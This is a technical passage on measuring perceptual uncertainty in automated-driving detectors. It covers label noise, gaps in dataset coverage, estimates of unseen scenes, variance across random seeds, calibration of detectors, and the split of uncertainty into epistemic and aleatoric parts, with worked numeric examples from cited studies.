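Testers measure a detector's position error as the difference between its box and the labelled box, so the result includes the label's error as well as the detector's. If σ_d is the spread of the detector's errors, σ_l the spread of the label errors and ρ the correlation between them, the spread σ_m of the measured differences is given by

σ_m² = σ_d² + σ_l² − 2ρ · σ_d · σ_l

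If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. With a measured spread of 0.25 metres and a label spread of 0.15 metres, the detector's own spread is √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20 metres.

Label noise can also make an influence factor appear to affect the detector when it does not. Suppose the detector's spread is 0.20 metres at every distance, while the label spread rises from 0.05 metres for near cars to 0.15 metres for far ones. The measured spread then rises from 0.21 to 0.25 metres, and a tester who ignores label noise would conclude that the detector gets worse with distance. Testers therefore need to estimate label spread separately for each distance band.

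The independence assumption fails when the detector and the labellers make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the measured 0.25 metres in the earlier example would correspond to a detector spread of 0.29 metres instead of 0.20. Shared errors can occur when both work from the same lidar returns and have to guess a car's length from its rear. They are also likely when a trained model drew the labels and people only corrected them, especially if that model resembles the detector under test. A detector can also learn its labellers' habits. If they draw every box 10 centimetres too long, the detector will learn to do the same, and the test will not show the error.

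Missing labels can similarly distort precision and recall. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the labellers marked 900, and a detector finds 800 without any false alarms. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the labellers', about 720 of those 800 have labels. The measured recall is 80 per cent, which is correct, but the measured precision is 90 per cent instead of 100. If the detector misses everyone the labellers missed, all 800 have labels, and the measured recall rises to 89 per cent. The test then leaves out half of the detector's 200 misses, probably those in the darkest or most hidden places.

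### Inferring the spread of lidar boxes

The public driving datasets KITTI and Waymo label each car with one box and give no measure of the box's uncertainty. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that uncertainty from the lidar returns. Its model assumes that each return comes from a nearby point on the surface of the box, plus random noise, and calculates how far each edge could move with the box still fitting the returns.

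If each return has independent noise of 0.2 metres, n returns from one side of a car locate that side to within about 0.2/√n metres, or 0.10 metres for four returns and 0.05 metres for sixteen. The side facing away from the sensor has no returns, so its position has to be estimated from what is already known about the length of cars. In Feng and colleagues' worked example with three returns, the spread is about 0.1 metres for the two observed edges and 0.3 metres for the other two. Across about 30,000 cars and vans in KITTI and 150,000 vehicles in Waymo's dataset, estimated uncertainty was lowest at the corner nearest the sensor. It rose with distance and fell with more returns.

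Feng and colleagues also built an overlap score that gives less weight to the uncertain parts of a label. It reversed the order of the two best lidar detectors they compared. STD led PointRCNN by 72.3 to 71.9 per cent in mean average precision with ordinary overlap, but PointRCNN led by 68.4 to 67.0 per cent with the new score. A small lead on a benchmark can therefore depend on how the testers treat parts of a car that the lidar did not see.

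They then used the inferred spread in training, so that the network relied less on doubtful boxes. Average precision rose from 88.6 to 92.2 per cent for the cars that KITTI classes as easy, but only from 78.7 to 79.2 per cent for the hard ones. Giving every label the same small variance did slightly better on hard cars, at 79.5 per cent. The benefit was smallest for the cars whose labels should be the least certain, so the results support accounting for label uncertainty but not this way of estimating it.

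The method covers only ambiguity about position, because it assumes that the class is right, that the labeller has assigned nearly all the lidar returns to the right object, and that the labelled box is correct on average. *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2020), an earlier paper from the project, shows a KITTI box that doesn't fully cover the returns near one corner of its car, which casts doubt on the last assumption.

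### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure how label mistakes affect a detector by adding a known number of mistakes to good labels. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) used 12,454 training images from BDD100K, all taken by day in clear weather. They deleted 5 per cent of the labels, gave another 5 per cent the wrong class, moved or resized 5 per cent, and transferred 5 per cent to other images, where they usually marked background.

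With these errors in 20 per cent of the training labels, the mean average precision of one network fell from 52.1 to 50.3 per cent. A larger network's fell further, from 56.8 to 52.9 per cent. Schubert and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity to memorise wrong labels. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst cite an experiment on everyday photographs in which omissions alone had a stronger effect. Leaving out 20 per cent of the training labels lowered mean average precision from about 70 to 65 per cent.

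The errors in BDD100K were random, so the correct labels for every kind of object still outnumbered the wrong ones. Real labellers are more likely to overlook people who are distant or half hidden, and if the network learns to overlook them too, its average performance over all objects may barely change. The small losses in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of how much harm systematic errors do.

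### Finding errors by loss inspection

Schubert and colleagues also used a trained detector to find suspicious labels. Their method calculates the training loss for each predicted or labelled box, and a person reviews the boxes with the highest loss. The loss combines errors in class and position from both stages of the detector. The first stage proposes objects, and the second classifies them and refines their boxes. If the network scores a person 0.95 as a pedestrian and 0.03 as a cyclist, the class part of the loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 when the label is "pedestrian" and −ln 0.03 = 3.5 when it is "cyclist". A missing label also produces a high loss, because the network gives a high score to an object where the labels show only background.

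The method works less well when the detector learned from faulty labels. Schubert and colleagues measured the method's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged boxes that are real errors with the share of errors found. For the smaller network on BDD100K, the score was 57 per cent after training on the original labels and 36 per cent after training on the corrupted ones.

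They then reviewed the 200 most suspicious boxes in each of several public test sets. They found at least 34 errors in BDD100K, including 26 wrong classes, and 96 in KITTI, including 75 labels with no visible object. Many of the KITTI errors were labels that remained after an object had disappeared behind something such as a bus, and the same error often appeared in several consecutive frames. The method selected the boxes most likely to be wrong, so these counts are not error rates, but they do show that testers can't assume public test labels are correct.

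Loss inspection can't find a labelling mistake that most labellers make. If 80 per cent of the people pushing bicycles are wrongly labelled "cyclist", a network that learns this proportion gives these labels a loss of 0.22 and the correct "pedestrian" labels a loss of 1.61. A reviewer who checked the labels with the highest loss first would see the correct ones before the wrong ones. Schubert and colleagues' mathematical argument for the method excludes this case by assuming that class errors are random and that the correct label remains the most likely.

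### Do contradictory labels set a ceiling?

No detector can match two labellers who contradict each other, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used disagreement between labellers to estimate the highest score a dataset's labels allow. They treated one person's boxes as detections and the other's as the truth, swapped the roles at random, and calculated mean average precision. Their main test used 5,000 everyday photographs from the LVIS dataset, which two people had labelled under the same guidelines. On random subsets of 500 images, the average score was 65.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, one of the best detectors at the time, scored 66.8 per cent. They concluded that the labels now limit results on LVIS more than the models do.

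But a detector can exceed this supposed ceiling. A comparison between two people includes the errors of both, while a perfect detector would differ from a label only by that label's error. In the earlier example, two labellers' edges differ by 0.21 metres, but a perfect detector's edge would differ from either by 0.15 metres. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out that a model could also exceed the ceiling by learning the habits of a dominant group of labellers. Their interval is wide partly because the subsets are small. If the spread shrinks with the number of images in the usual way, the interval for all 5,000 would be roughly 64.3 to 65.9 per cent, and Co-DETR would already be above it.

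On chest X-rays, the best model scored 31 per cent, well below the estimated ceiling of 44 to 50 per cent, so labels were not the main limit there. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also compared the original labels of COCO, another set of everyday photographs, with labels that a different group had made under different guidelines. The two sets of labels matched with a score of only 28 per cent. Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement, but some annotation files appeared to be incomplete, so the researchers did not treat this figure as a ceiling.

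None of the five datasets contains driving recordings made for automated vehicles, so the LVIS figure doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector. A developer could calculate an equivalent figure for road scenes by having several people label part of the test set under the same guidelines, which Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst recommend for datasets in general.

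## Gaps in the training and test data

Even perfect labels cover only recorded scenes. If developers never recorded a wheelchair user at night, the detector has no such example to learn from, and testers have none to test it on. Training and test data tend to share these gaps because developers often split one set of recordings into the two.

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians on foot and 50 per cent of those in wheelchairs, who make up 1 per cent of encounters. Its true overall miss rate is 5.45 per cent. A test set without wheelchair users gives 5 per cent, which is close to the true rate but does not reveal that the detector is ten times as likely to miss someone in a wheelchair. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a person detector could appear almost perfect because the test data contain no pedestrians.

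Perceptual uncertainty increases when relevant situations are missing from the data or too few, because the model has learned less. Czarnecki and Salay write that it "will be reduced", but "increased" is the word that fits their argument. Arnez and colleagues also trace epistemic uncertainty to datasets that are too small or represent the ODD poorly. A gap in the test data can lower the measured error rate, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty on the road.

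### Counts per condition

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the images or objects recorded in each condition. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the driving dataset of that name, describes tags for six weather conditions, six scene types and three times of day, and reports about as many night videos as day videos. Combinations of tags are less balanced. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) lists 67 foggy night images among the dataset's 69,863 training images and 7 among its 10,000 validation images.

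The same paper requires at least 200 images and 500 people to test person detection in a given condition. Only three of the six combinations of place (city, residential street or highway) and time (day or night) qualify: city by day, city at night and residential street by day. If a detector misses 20 per cent of 500 people, the margin of sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, provided that the people are independent cases.

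Counts of how many images show each condition depend on how accurate and detailed the images' tags are. BDD100K has no severity levels, so thin mist and dense fog get the same tag. Software can add missing tags, but a network that the dataset's creators trained for this was right only about 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Such errors distort the counts of rare conditions most. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show foggy nights. A tagger that finds 60 of them but also mistags 1 per cent of the other images as foggy nights would tag 1,059 images as foggy nights, 94 per cent of them wrongly.

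Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, compared the elements of an operational design domain (ODD) with what driving datasets record. Road users are well annotated, but weather is at best described in general terms, and temporary changes to the road are rarely annotated. Weather archives and OpenStreetMap, a public map, can supply some of the missing information afterwards. Kroth and colleagues also cite a survey in which 48 of 191 datasets came from Europe and 40 from the United States, but these counts don't measure how many streets each dataset covers.

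Filling a gap changes the proportions of the whole dataset. The method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, therefore checks whether the proportions match the ODD before checking whether all combinations occur. Testers who record extra rare scenes can correct for the changed proportions by weighting the results. For example, suppose half the test images show night, but night makes up 15 per cent of driving. Miss rates of 5 per cent by day and 15 per cent at night then average 10 per cent in the test, but 6.5 per cent when weighted by each condition's share of driving.

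### Pairs of conditions

A dataset can contain many night scenes and many wheelchair users but no wheelchair users at night. When such gaps leave a class appearing under only one condition in training, a network may learn that condition as a sign of the class, according to DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed measuring how many pairs of conditions the data contain. With ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "night" and "rain", the calculation is:

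- Ten attributes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
- Each pair has four possible values: both present, only the first, only the second, or neither.
- The data therefore have 45 × 4 = 180 pair values to cover.

Pair coverage is the share of possible value pairs, each combining values of two different attributes, that occur at least once in the data. Ten attributes with two values each have 180 such pairs, while covering every combination of all ten would require 1,024 different kinds of scene. The saving grows with the number of attributes. Twenty attributes with three values each have only 1,710 pairs but about 3.5 billion complete combinations.

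However, six images are enough to cover all 180 pair values, giving 100 per cent pair coverage, although six are too few to train or test a detector. In one image every attribute is absent. Each attribute is present in three of the other five images, and no two attributes share the same three. Any two attributes then occur together in at least one image, and each occurs without the other in another. The six images contain at most 720 of the 960 possible values for three attributes at a time, so they could include wheelchair users at night and wheelchair users in rain, but none on a rainy night.

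The idea comes from software testing, where one test of a faulty combination often exposes the fault. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, so one occurrence of a combination may not influence it. Cheng and colleagues' measure can require a minimum number of examples for each pair value, but experts must choose that number.

Testers can also compare two datasets directly. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines set-difference coverage as the share of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. If the test set contains 150 pair values and 12 of them never occur in the training set, set-difference coverage is 8 per cent. Combinations absent from both datasets don't affect this figure.

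### Coverage in the model's feature space

Someone has to name conditions before counting them. A network can instead convert each image into a list of numbers, called features, which are close together for images the network treats as similar. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* uses an autoencoder to compute these features, then picks out images with few close neighbours. This could flag a few images of wheelchair users in a large dataset, even if nobody had tagged the wheelchairs.

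The method can only pick out images that exist, so it cannot reveal situations that nobody recorded. It also depends on which images the network treats as similar. A network trained on people on foot may ignore wheels and group an image of a wheelchair user with the many images of pedestrians, so the method would miss it. Conversely, an isolated image may show a dirty lens rather than a rare situation.

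### Estimating what nobody has recorded

None of these measures can list situations that are missing from both the data and the developers' list of conditions. Statistics can, however, estimate how common such situations are. Good and Turing found that the number of types seen exactly once is enough for an estimate:

P(next scene is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen once, and n is the number of scenes drawn independently. If 120 of 10,000 scenes belong to types seen once, the estimate is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 per cent. A scene removed at random has a 1.2 per cent chance of being one of those 120, in which case its type does not occur among the other 9,999. The next scene on the road has nearly the same chance of belonging to a type absent from the 10,000 scenes. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the exact statement and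 notes a bias in the estimate.

The formula gives the total probability of unseen types, but not what they are or how dangerous they are. Its result also depends on how finely the developers divide scenes into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) showed this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. As they refined 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, the share of the data in poorly covered states rose.

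Pal and colleagues extend the idea to types with too few examples, and split overall accuracy into a part from well-covered types and a part from poorly covered ones. If poorly covered types make up 10 per cent of encounters, and accuracy is 60 per cent on them and 95 per cent on the rest, overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent. But in their experiments they used observed frequencies as probabilities, so types that were never observed got a probability of zero. They also counted overlapping time windows as separate observations.

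The rule of three applies when testers have seen no failures. If a detector fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If a detector misses none of 3,000 independent pedestrians, its miss rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. Likewise, a type of scene that has not occurred in 3,000 draws probably makes up less than 0.1 per cent of scenes. The exact formula is better for small samples. A detector that made no mistakes on BDD100K's seven foggy night validation images could still have a failure rate as high as 35 per cent on such images.

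### How many driving scenarios are enough?

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, estimated how much data a complete collection of highway scenarios would need. A network sorted three-second scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways into categories by the vehicles' positions and speeds. The researchers then added an imaginary category with a probability of 0.1 per cent and simulated drawing scenarios until every category had appeared. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95 per cent confidence, with an earlier result for artificial data in the first row.

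| Number of categories | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 15 (artificial) | 2,991 |
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The figure for 15 categories is almost exactly what the rule of three gives, because the imaginary category is by far the rarest. With 128 categories, some known categories are probably even rarer than the imaginary one. A category with a single example among the 9,841 training scenarios has an estimated probability of about 0.01 per cent, and drawing it again with 95 per cent confidence takes about 29,500 scenarios. The 14,058 scenarios in the training and test sets would therefore be enough with 64 categories but not with 128, even though the recordings are the same.

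Roßberg and colleagues describe their figures as approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and vehicles staying in lane, so the category frequencies differ from those in real traffic. Their scenarios describe vehicle movements without light or weather, so even a complete collection could lack every condition that makes a pedestrian hard to see.

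### Video frames and rare situations

Consecutive video frames are not independent samples. A woman who takes 10 seconds to cross the road appears in 100 frames at 10 frames per second, but this is only one encounter. If 3,000 frames without a miss come from 30 such encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 9.5 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent frames would give.

The Good-Turing estimate is distorted even more. A type of scene that the car encountered once appears 100 times in the data, so hardly any type appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to nearly zero. Testers should therefore count encounters instead of frames, although even separate encounters may not be independent, since they may share a street, a day and a car.

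Most of the chance of meeting a situation missing from the data comes from situations that are individually very rare. If there were 1,000 such types, each occurring once in 100,000 encounters, together they would make up 1 per cent of encounters. A sample of 10,000 independent encounters would contain about 95 of these types, and the other 905 would still make up 0.9 per cent of encounters. Halving that share would take roughly another 69,000 encounters, nearly all of them ordinary. *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) notes that data from simply driving as many kilometres as possible "may be highly repetitive".

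### Adding and withholding data

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a gap, such as a lack of rainy images, is to train two detectors on equal numbers of images, one set with rain and one without, and test both on the same rainy images. Many experiments instead train one detector on clear weather and test it in rain, as *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does with BDD100K. The resulting drop in performance combines the effect of the training gap with the effect of the information that rain removes from the image.

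For some tasks, a condition such as night may not reduce accuracy once the training data cover it. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for changes between training and use, includes a test in which a network was trained on 64,993 BDD100K images, about half of them taken in daytime. The network only had to recognise which kinds of object an image contained. It did slightly better on 4,742 non-daytime images than on a mixed set. Other researchers had found that networks did worse at night on detection and segmentation. According to *WILDS*, the results probably differ because recognising a car by its tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around it.

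The largest study of data quantity is *STELLAR*, from the driverless taxi company Waymo. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 3D detectors on up to about 50 million examples from more than ten US cities, taking only one example from each 10-second segment to avoid near-duplicates. More data reduced the training objective's final loss for every model size, but each increase helped less than the one before.

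That flattening differs from the power law reported for other kinds of model, in which loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses such a law to estimate how much data is needed by networks that drive directly from sensor data. If the exponent were −0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would reduce the loss by 7 per cent, and halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data. Li and colleagues suggest that their detectors did not follow a power law because another model had produced most of the labels and because driving data are repetitive even across separate segments.

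Their comparison of training stages supports the point about labels. A medium-sized model trained only on the 798 segments of Waymo's public dataset scored 66.8 per cent on a version of average precision that also accounts for heading. Training it first on the 50 million examples raised the score to 71.5 per cent, and adding a stage with 600,000 segments labelled by people raised it to 75.7 per cent. The human-labelled stage added nearly as much as the 50-million-example stage with about 1 per cent as many examples, though each stage also gave the model more training steps.

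Li and colleagues report their main results by object class, not by weather or light, so the results don't show which gaps the extra data filled. Choosing data deliberately may be more efficient. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study of driving models in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. None of these results includes estimated uncertainty. Phan and colleagues measured it for different amounts of training data but didn't vary which conditions the data contained.

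### Whether coverage predicts errors

Coverage is useful as evidence of safety only if detectors trained on data with higher coverage make fewer errors. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tested a related claim on six small tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They separated the test cases that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. This share differed between the groups in nearly every comparison, which they interpret as evidence that coverage can predict errors. Calculating coverage in a learned feature space increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it the same in 5 and reduced it in 3.

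Much of this difference may come from the sizes of the groups. On one dataset, a classifier with 93 per cent accuracy got about 322 test cases right and 24 wrong. Any 24 cases contain fewer combinations than 322, whether or not the combinations cause errors. Group size would also explain why Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, which get fewer cases wrong. Comparing groups of equal size would show whether this explanation is right. Cody and Freeman also used the labels of the test cases to learn the feature space, which favours the method.

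Experiments that change the training data have had mixed results. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a study in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. In a pilot study with simple models and one public dataset, Lanus and colleagues made some combinations more common than others in the training data. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

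Some newer methods rely on this link without testing it. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to find conditions missing from a test set and add computer-generated images of them. The method keeps the new images if they improve coverage, but that does not show that a detector's errors on them match its errors on real scenes.

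Coverage tables are currently better at revealing gaps in the data than at showing that the data are sufficient. If the data contain no wheelchair users at night, nobody has measured how the detector handles them, and the developer has to record some or exclude the situation from the ODD. Even if the data contain 50, the developer still needs to know the detector's miss rate on them. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) says that 100 per cent coverage is not always practical or necessary, and leaves suitable thresholds to future work. Setting thresholds would require training detectors on equally large datasets with different coverage, then comparing their miss rates and calibration on a separate test set with enough examples of each condition.

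## The model: class, size and training

Two detectors trained on the same recordings and labels can give different answers for the same person. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the training data has visible legs and an upright outline. One network may rely on the legs and another on the outline, and both could do equally well on a test set of similar pedestrians. They would disagree about the woman at the kerb, because the parked car hides her legs. Which cue a network learns to use depends on design decisions and chance, because the data don't determine it.

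### Why the same data give different models

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations, and each arrangement makes some patterns easier to learn than others. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict classes and boxes together. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing objects and then classifying them. Transformer detectors such as DETR relate every part of the image to every other part. A network's capacity grows with its number of parameters. A small network may be unable to represent a rare kind of pedestrian separately, while a large one can memorise individual images, including their wrong labels.

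Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. A program generates both from a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different model. Developers also choose the loss function, which sets the penalty for each kind of mistake, and the augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or darkened ones. They choose when to stop training as well. A network that trains for longer fits its training images more closely.

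### Telling a design choice from chance

To measure the effect of one choice, testers keep the data and everything else fixed. They train each version several times with different random seeds, then compare the difference between versions with the spread between seeds. Suppose five detectors trained with one loss function miss 12.0 per cent of pedestrians on average, and five trained with another miss 13.0 per cent. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, the difference of 1.0 point has a standard error of 0.6 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.38 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only one run of each version, a difference that large would arise by chance in about a quarter of comparisons.

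Changing the seed varies all the random factors at once, as *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) explains, so it shows their combined effect but not which matters most. The effect on average accuracy is often small when training data are plentiful. *LUMA* (2026), a benchmark of segmentation networks, found a standard deviation across seeds of 0.11 points of mIoU on Cityscapes and 0.49 on ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes. Two runs of the same setting should differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations in only 5 per cent of cases, so a difference of more than 0.3 points between two settings on Cityscapes is probably not due to the seed alone.

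*Order Matters* (2026) applies the test to a new module in four transformer detectors on COCO. Average precision rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.06 to 0.15. The gains are larger than the variation between seeds, but each baseline is a single score with no standard deviation.

Seeds matter far more when a detector learns a new task from a few examples. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds averaged 28 per cent of the score. On a dataset of lacrosse images, three seeds gave mean average precisions of 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 per cent. A developer who adds a rare class from a few recordings could see similar variation, which a single training run would not reveal.

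Detectors trained with different seeds can have similar average scores and still disagree about individual objects. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of 5,000 pedestrians, independently of each other, chance changes each miss rate by only about 0.4 points, yet the detectors disagree about 18 per cent of the pedestrians. Real detectors tend to miss the same difficult people, so they disagree less than this. To measure how much the seed affects perceptual uncertainty, testers should therefore count disagreements per object as well as compare averages.

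Repeated training runs can miss some of this variation if they all start from the same model. Many developers now begin with a foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large general collection of images. *Stranger Things* (2026) trained a recogniser four times from one such model, DINOv3, and the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.5 percentage points. Because all four runs used the same pretrained weights, the experiment could not measure how much a different pretraining run would have changed the results.

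### Size and calibration in image classifiers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers of the time were more overconfident. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer families, such as Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent families of classifier with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the recent families were underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4 per cent, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly and had a calibration error of 3.8 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 1.6 and 2.1 per cent respectively, so most of the difference was easy to correct.

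These families differ in architecture, pretraining and training method, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the underconfidence. The ranking also depended on the data. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods of pixels, were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, isolated the effect of the loss function by training one architecture, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, and label smoothing trains the network towards a score slightly below 1 for the correct class.

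| Loss function | Calibration error (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.2 ± 0.2 | 76.8 ± 0.6 |
| Label smoothing | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 76.8 ± 0.1 |
| Focal loss | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 75.9 ± 0.4 |

The values after the ± signs are standard deviations. Changing the loss function reduced calibration error by 5 to 7 points, many times the spread between runs, and barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, label smoothing made calibration slightly worse, possibly because it left an already accurate network underconfident.

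The stopping point had a similar effect. When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, calibration was best after about 60. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while the calibration error grew. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks may get a more overconfident model than one who stops earlier. A larger network may also become overconfident sooner than a smaller one, so comparing the two after the same number of passes mixes the effects of size and stopping point.

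### Calibration of driving detectors

Beemelmanns and colleagues found that class scores were too high for both their unmodified 3D detectors and the ensembles, so driving detectors don't simply follow the trend towards underconfidence.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares five camera detectors, each trained for 100 passes over the same 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. These are the results on clear test images, with a required overlap of 0.5.

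| Detector | Type | Mean average precision (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Small, one-stage | 60.2 | 1.6 |
| YOLOv8m | Medium, one-stage | 67.0 | 2.0 |
| YOLO11m | Medium, one-stage | 68.2 | 2.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 55.9 | 20.2 |
| DETR | Transformer | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The medium YOLOv8 was more accurate than the small one but had a slightly higher calibration error. Mahin and colleagues used one seed, so a difference of 0.4 points could be due to chance.

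The gaps between YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR are much too large for that, but architecture may not be the cause. DETR's low accuracy suggests that the shared training settings, including the learning rate, did not suit it. PETR, the transformer detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested on nuScenes, had an error of 8.6 per cent before correction. The datasets and matching rules differ, but PETR's result shows that a transformer design doesn't have to produce an error above 40 per cent.

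The calibration error also depends on which boxes it includes. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 9 are right. The confident boxes have a calibration error of 0.20, but the error over all 1,000 is only 0.02. YOLO's low calibration errors could be due to many such near-zero boxes. Its night results fit this explanation, because all three YOLO detectors lost more than half their mean average precision while their calibration errors fell to about 1.4 per cent. Kuzucu and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, show that common test protocols measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of detections. They score both on only the boxes whose confidence passes a threshold, which are the ones a vehicle would use.

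Networks that output a variance can also be overconfident. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven networks that estimate the shape of a scene from images. All seven were overconfident wherever the true shape was available for comparison, and longer training did not help. When the researchers trained a confidence output until it minimised the loss, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones. Kendall and Gal's loss trains a network to match its predicted variance to its squared error on the training data. If the typical error is 0.5 metres in training and 1 metre on new roads, the network outputs a variance of 0.25 m² when it should output 1 m².

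### Reading causes from the two kinds of uncertainty

Training many detectors to measure each factor takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to train one ensemble, or one network with dropout, and split its estimated uncertainty with the entropy formula. The tester then attributes the epistemic part to the model and gaps in the data, and the aleatoric part to the scene, sensors and labels. Arnez and colleagues, for example, expect epistemic uncertainty to rise in unfamiliar weather or light and to fall as developers add data.

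If the shortcut is valid, the estimates should respond to three changes as follows.

| Change | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Falls | Stays level |
| More label noise | Stays level | Rises |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Rises | Stays level |

The entropy formula cannot match all these predictions. For two classes, total entropy is at most 1 bit. If every network in an ensemble gives a shape in fog a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian, the aleatoric part takes up the full 1 bit and the epistemic part must be zero, even if no network has ever seen a similar shape. The formula can therefore rate a scene that is both ambiguous and unfamiliar as purely ambiguous.

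The network also has to learn the aleatoric estimate. Arnez and colleagues warn that a variance output can be wrong for inputs noisier than those in the training data. The error then comes from a gap in the data, although the estimate is supposed to reflect only noise.

### Changing the amount of data and the labels

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the predictions for data and labels. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of the training data. In the other they used all the data but shuffled between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels. They used two sets of small images, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity, and repeated each experiment five times. They later ran a cheaper version on ImageNet.

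True uncertainty cannot be observed, so the study used the error rate as a stand-in and calculated its correlation with each uncertainty estimate as the condition changed. The table shows the results for ensembles with the entropy formula. "From scratch" means that training began with random weights, and "pretrained" means that every network in the ensemble began with the same weights, learned on ImageNet. Where an ImageNet figure should be 0, the table gives its absolute value.

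| Experiment and estimate | Should be | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data, epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Amount of data, aleatoric | 0 | −0.90 | Above 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Label noise, aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Label noise, epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | Above 0.9 | 0.02 |

Each estimate responded to the change it is meant to measure. The aleatoric estimate also changed with the amount of data in all three cases, contrary to the prediction that it would not. On CIFAR-10, it rose with more data when the networks were trained from scratch and fell when they were pretrained. Phan and colleagues' aleatoric estimate for vehicles on virtual streets also fell with more data.

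The rise may come from how long the networks were trained. To avoid underfitting, de Jong and colleagues increased the number of passes through the data in proportion to the cut in its size, so networks given 1 per cent of the images trained on each image 100 times as often as networks given the full set. Training for that many passes can make each network overconfident, which lowers the aleatoric estimate regardless of how ambiguous the images are.

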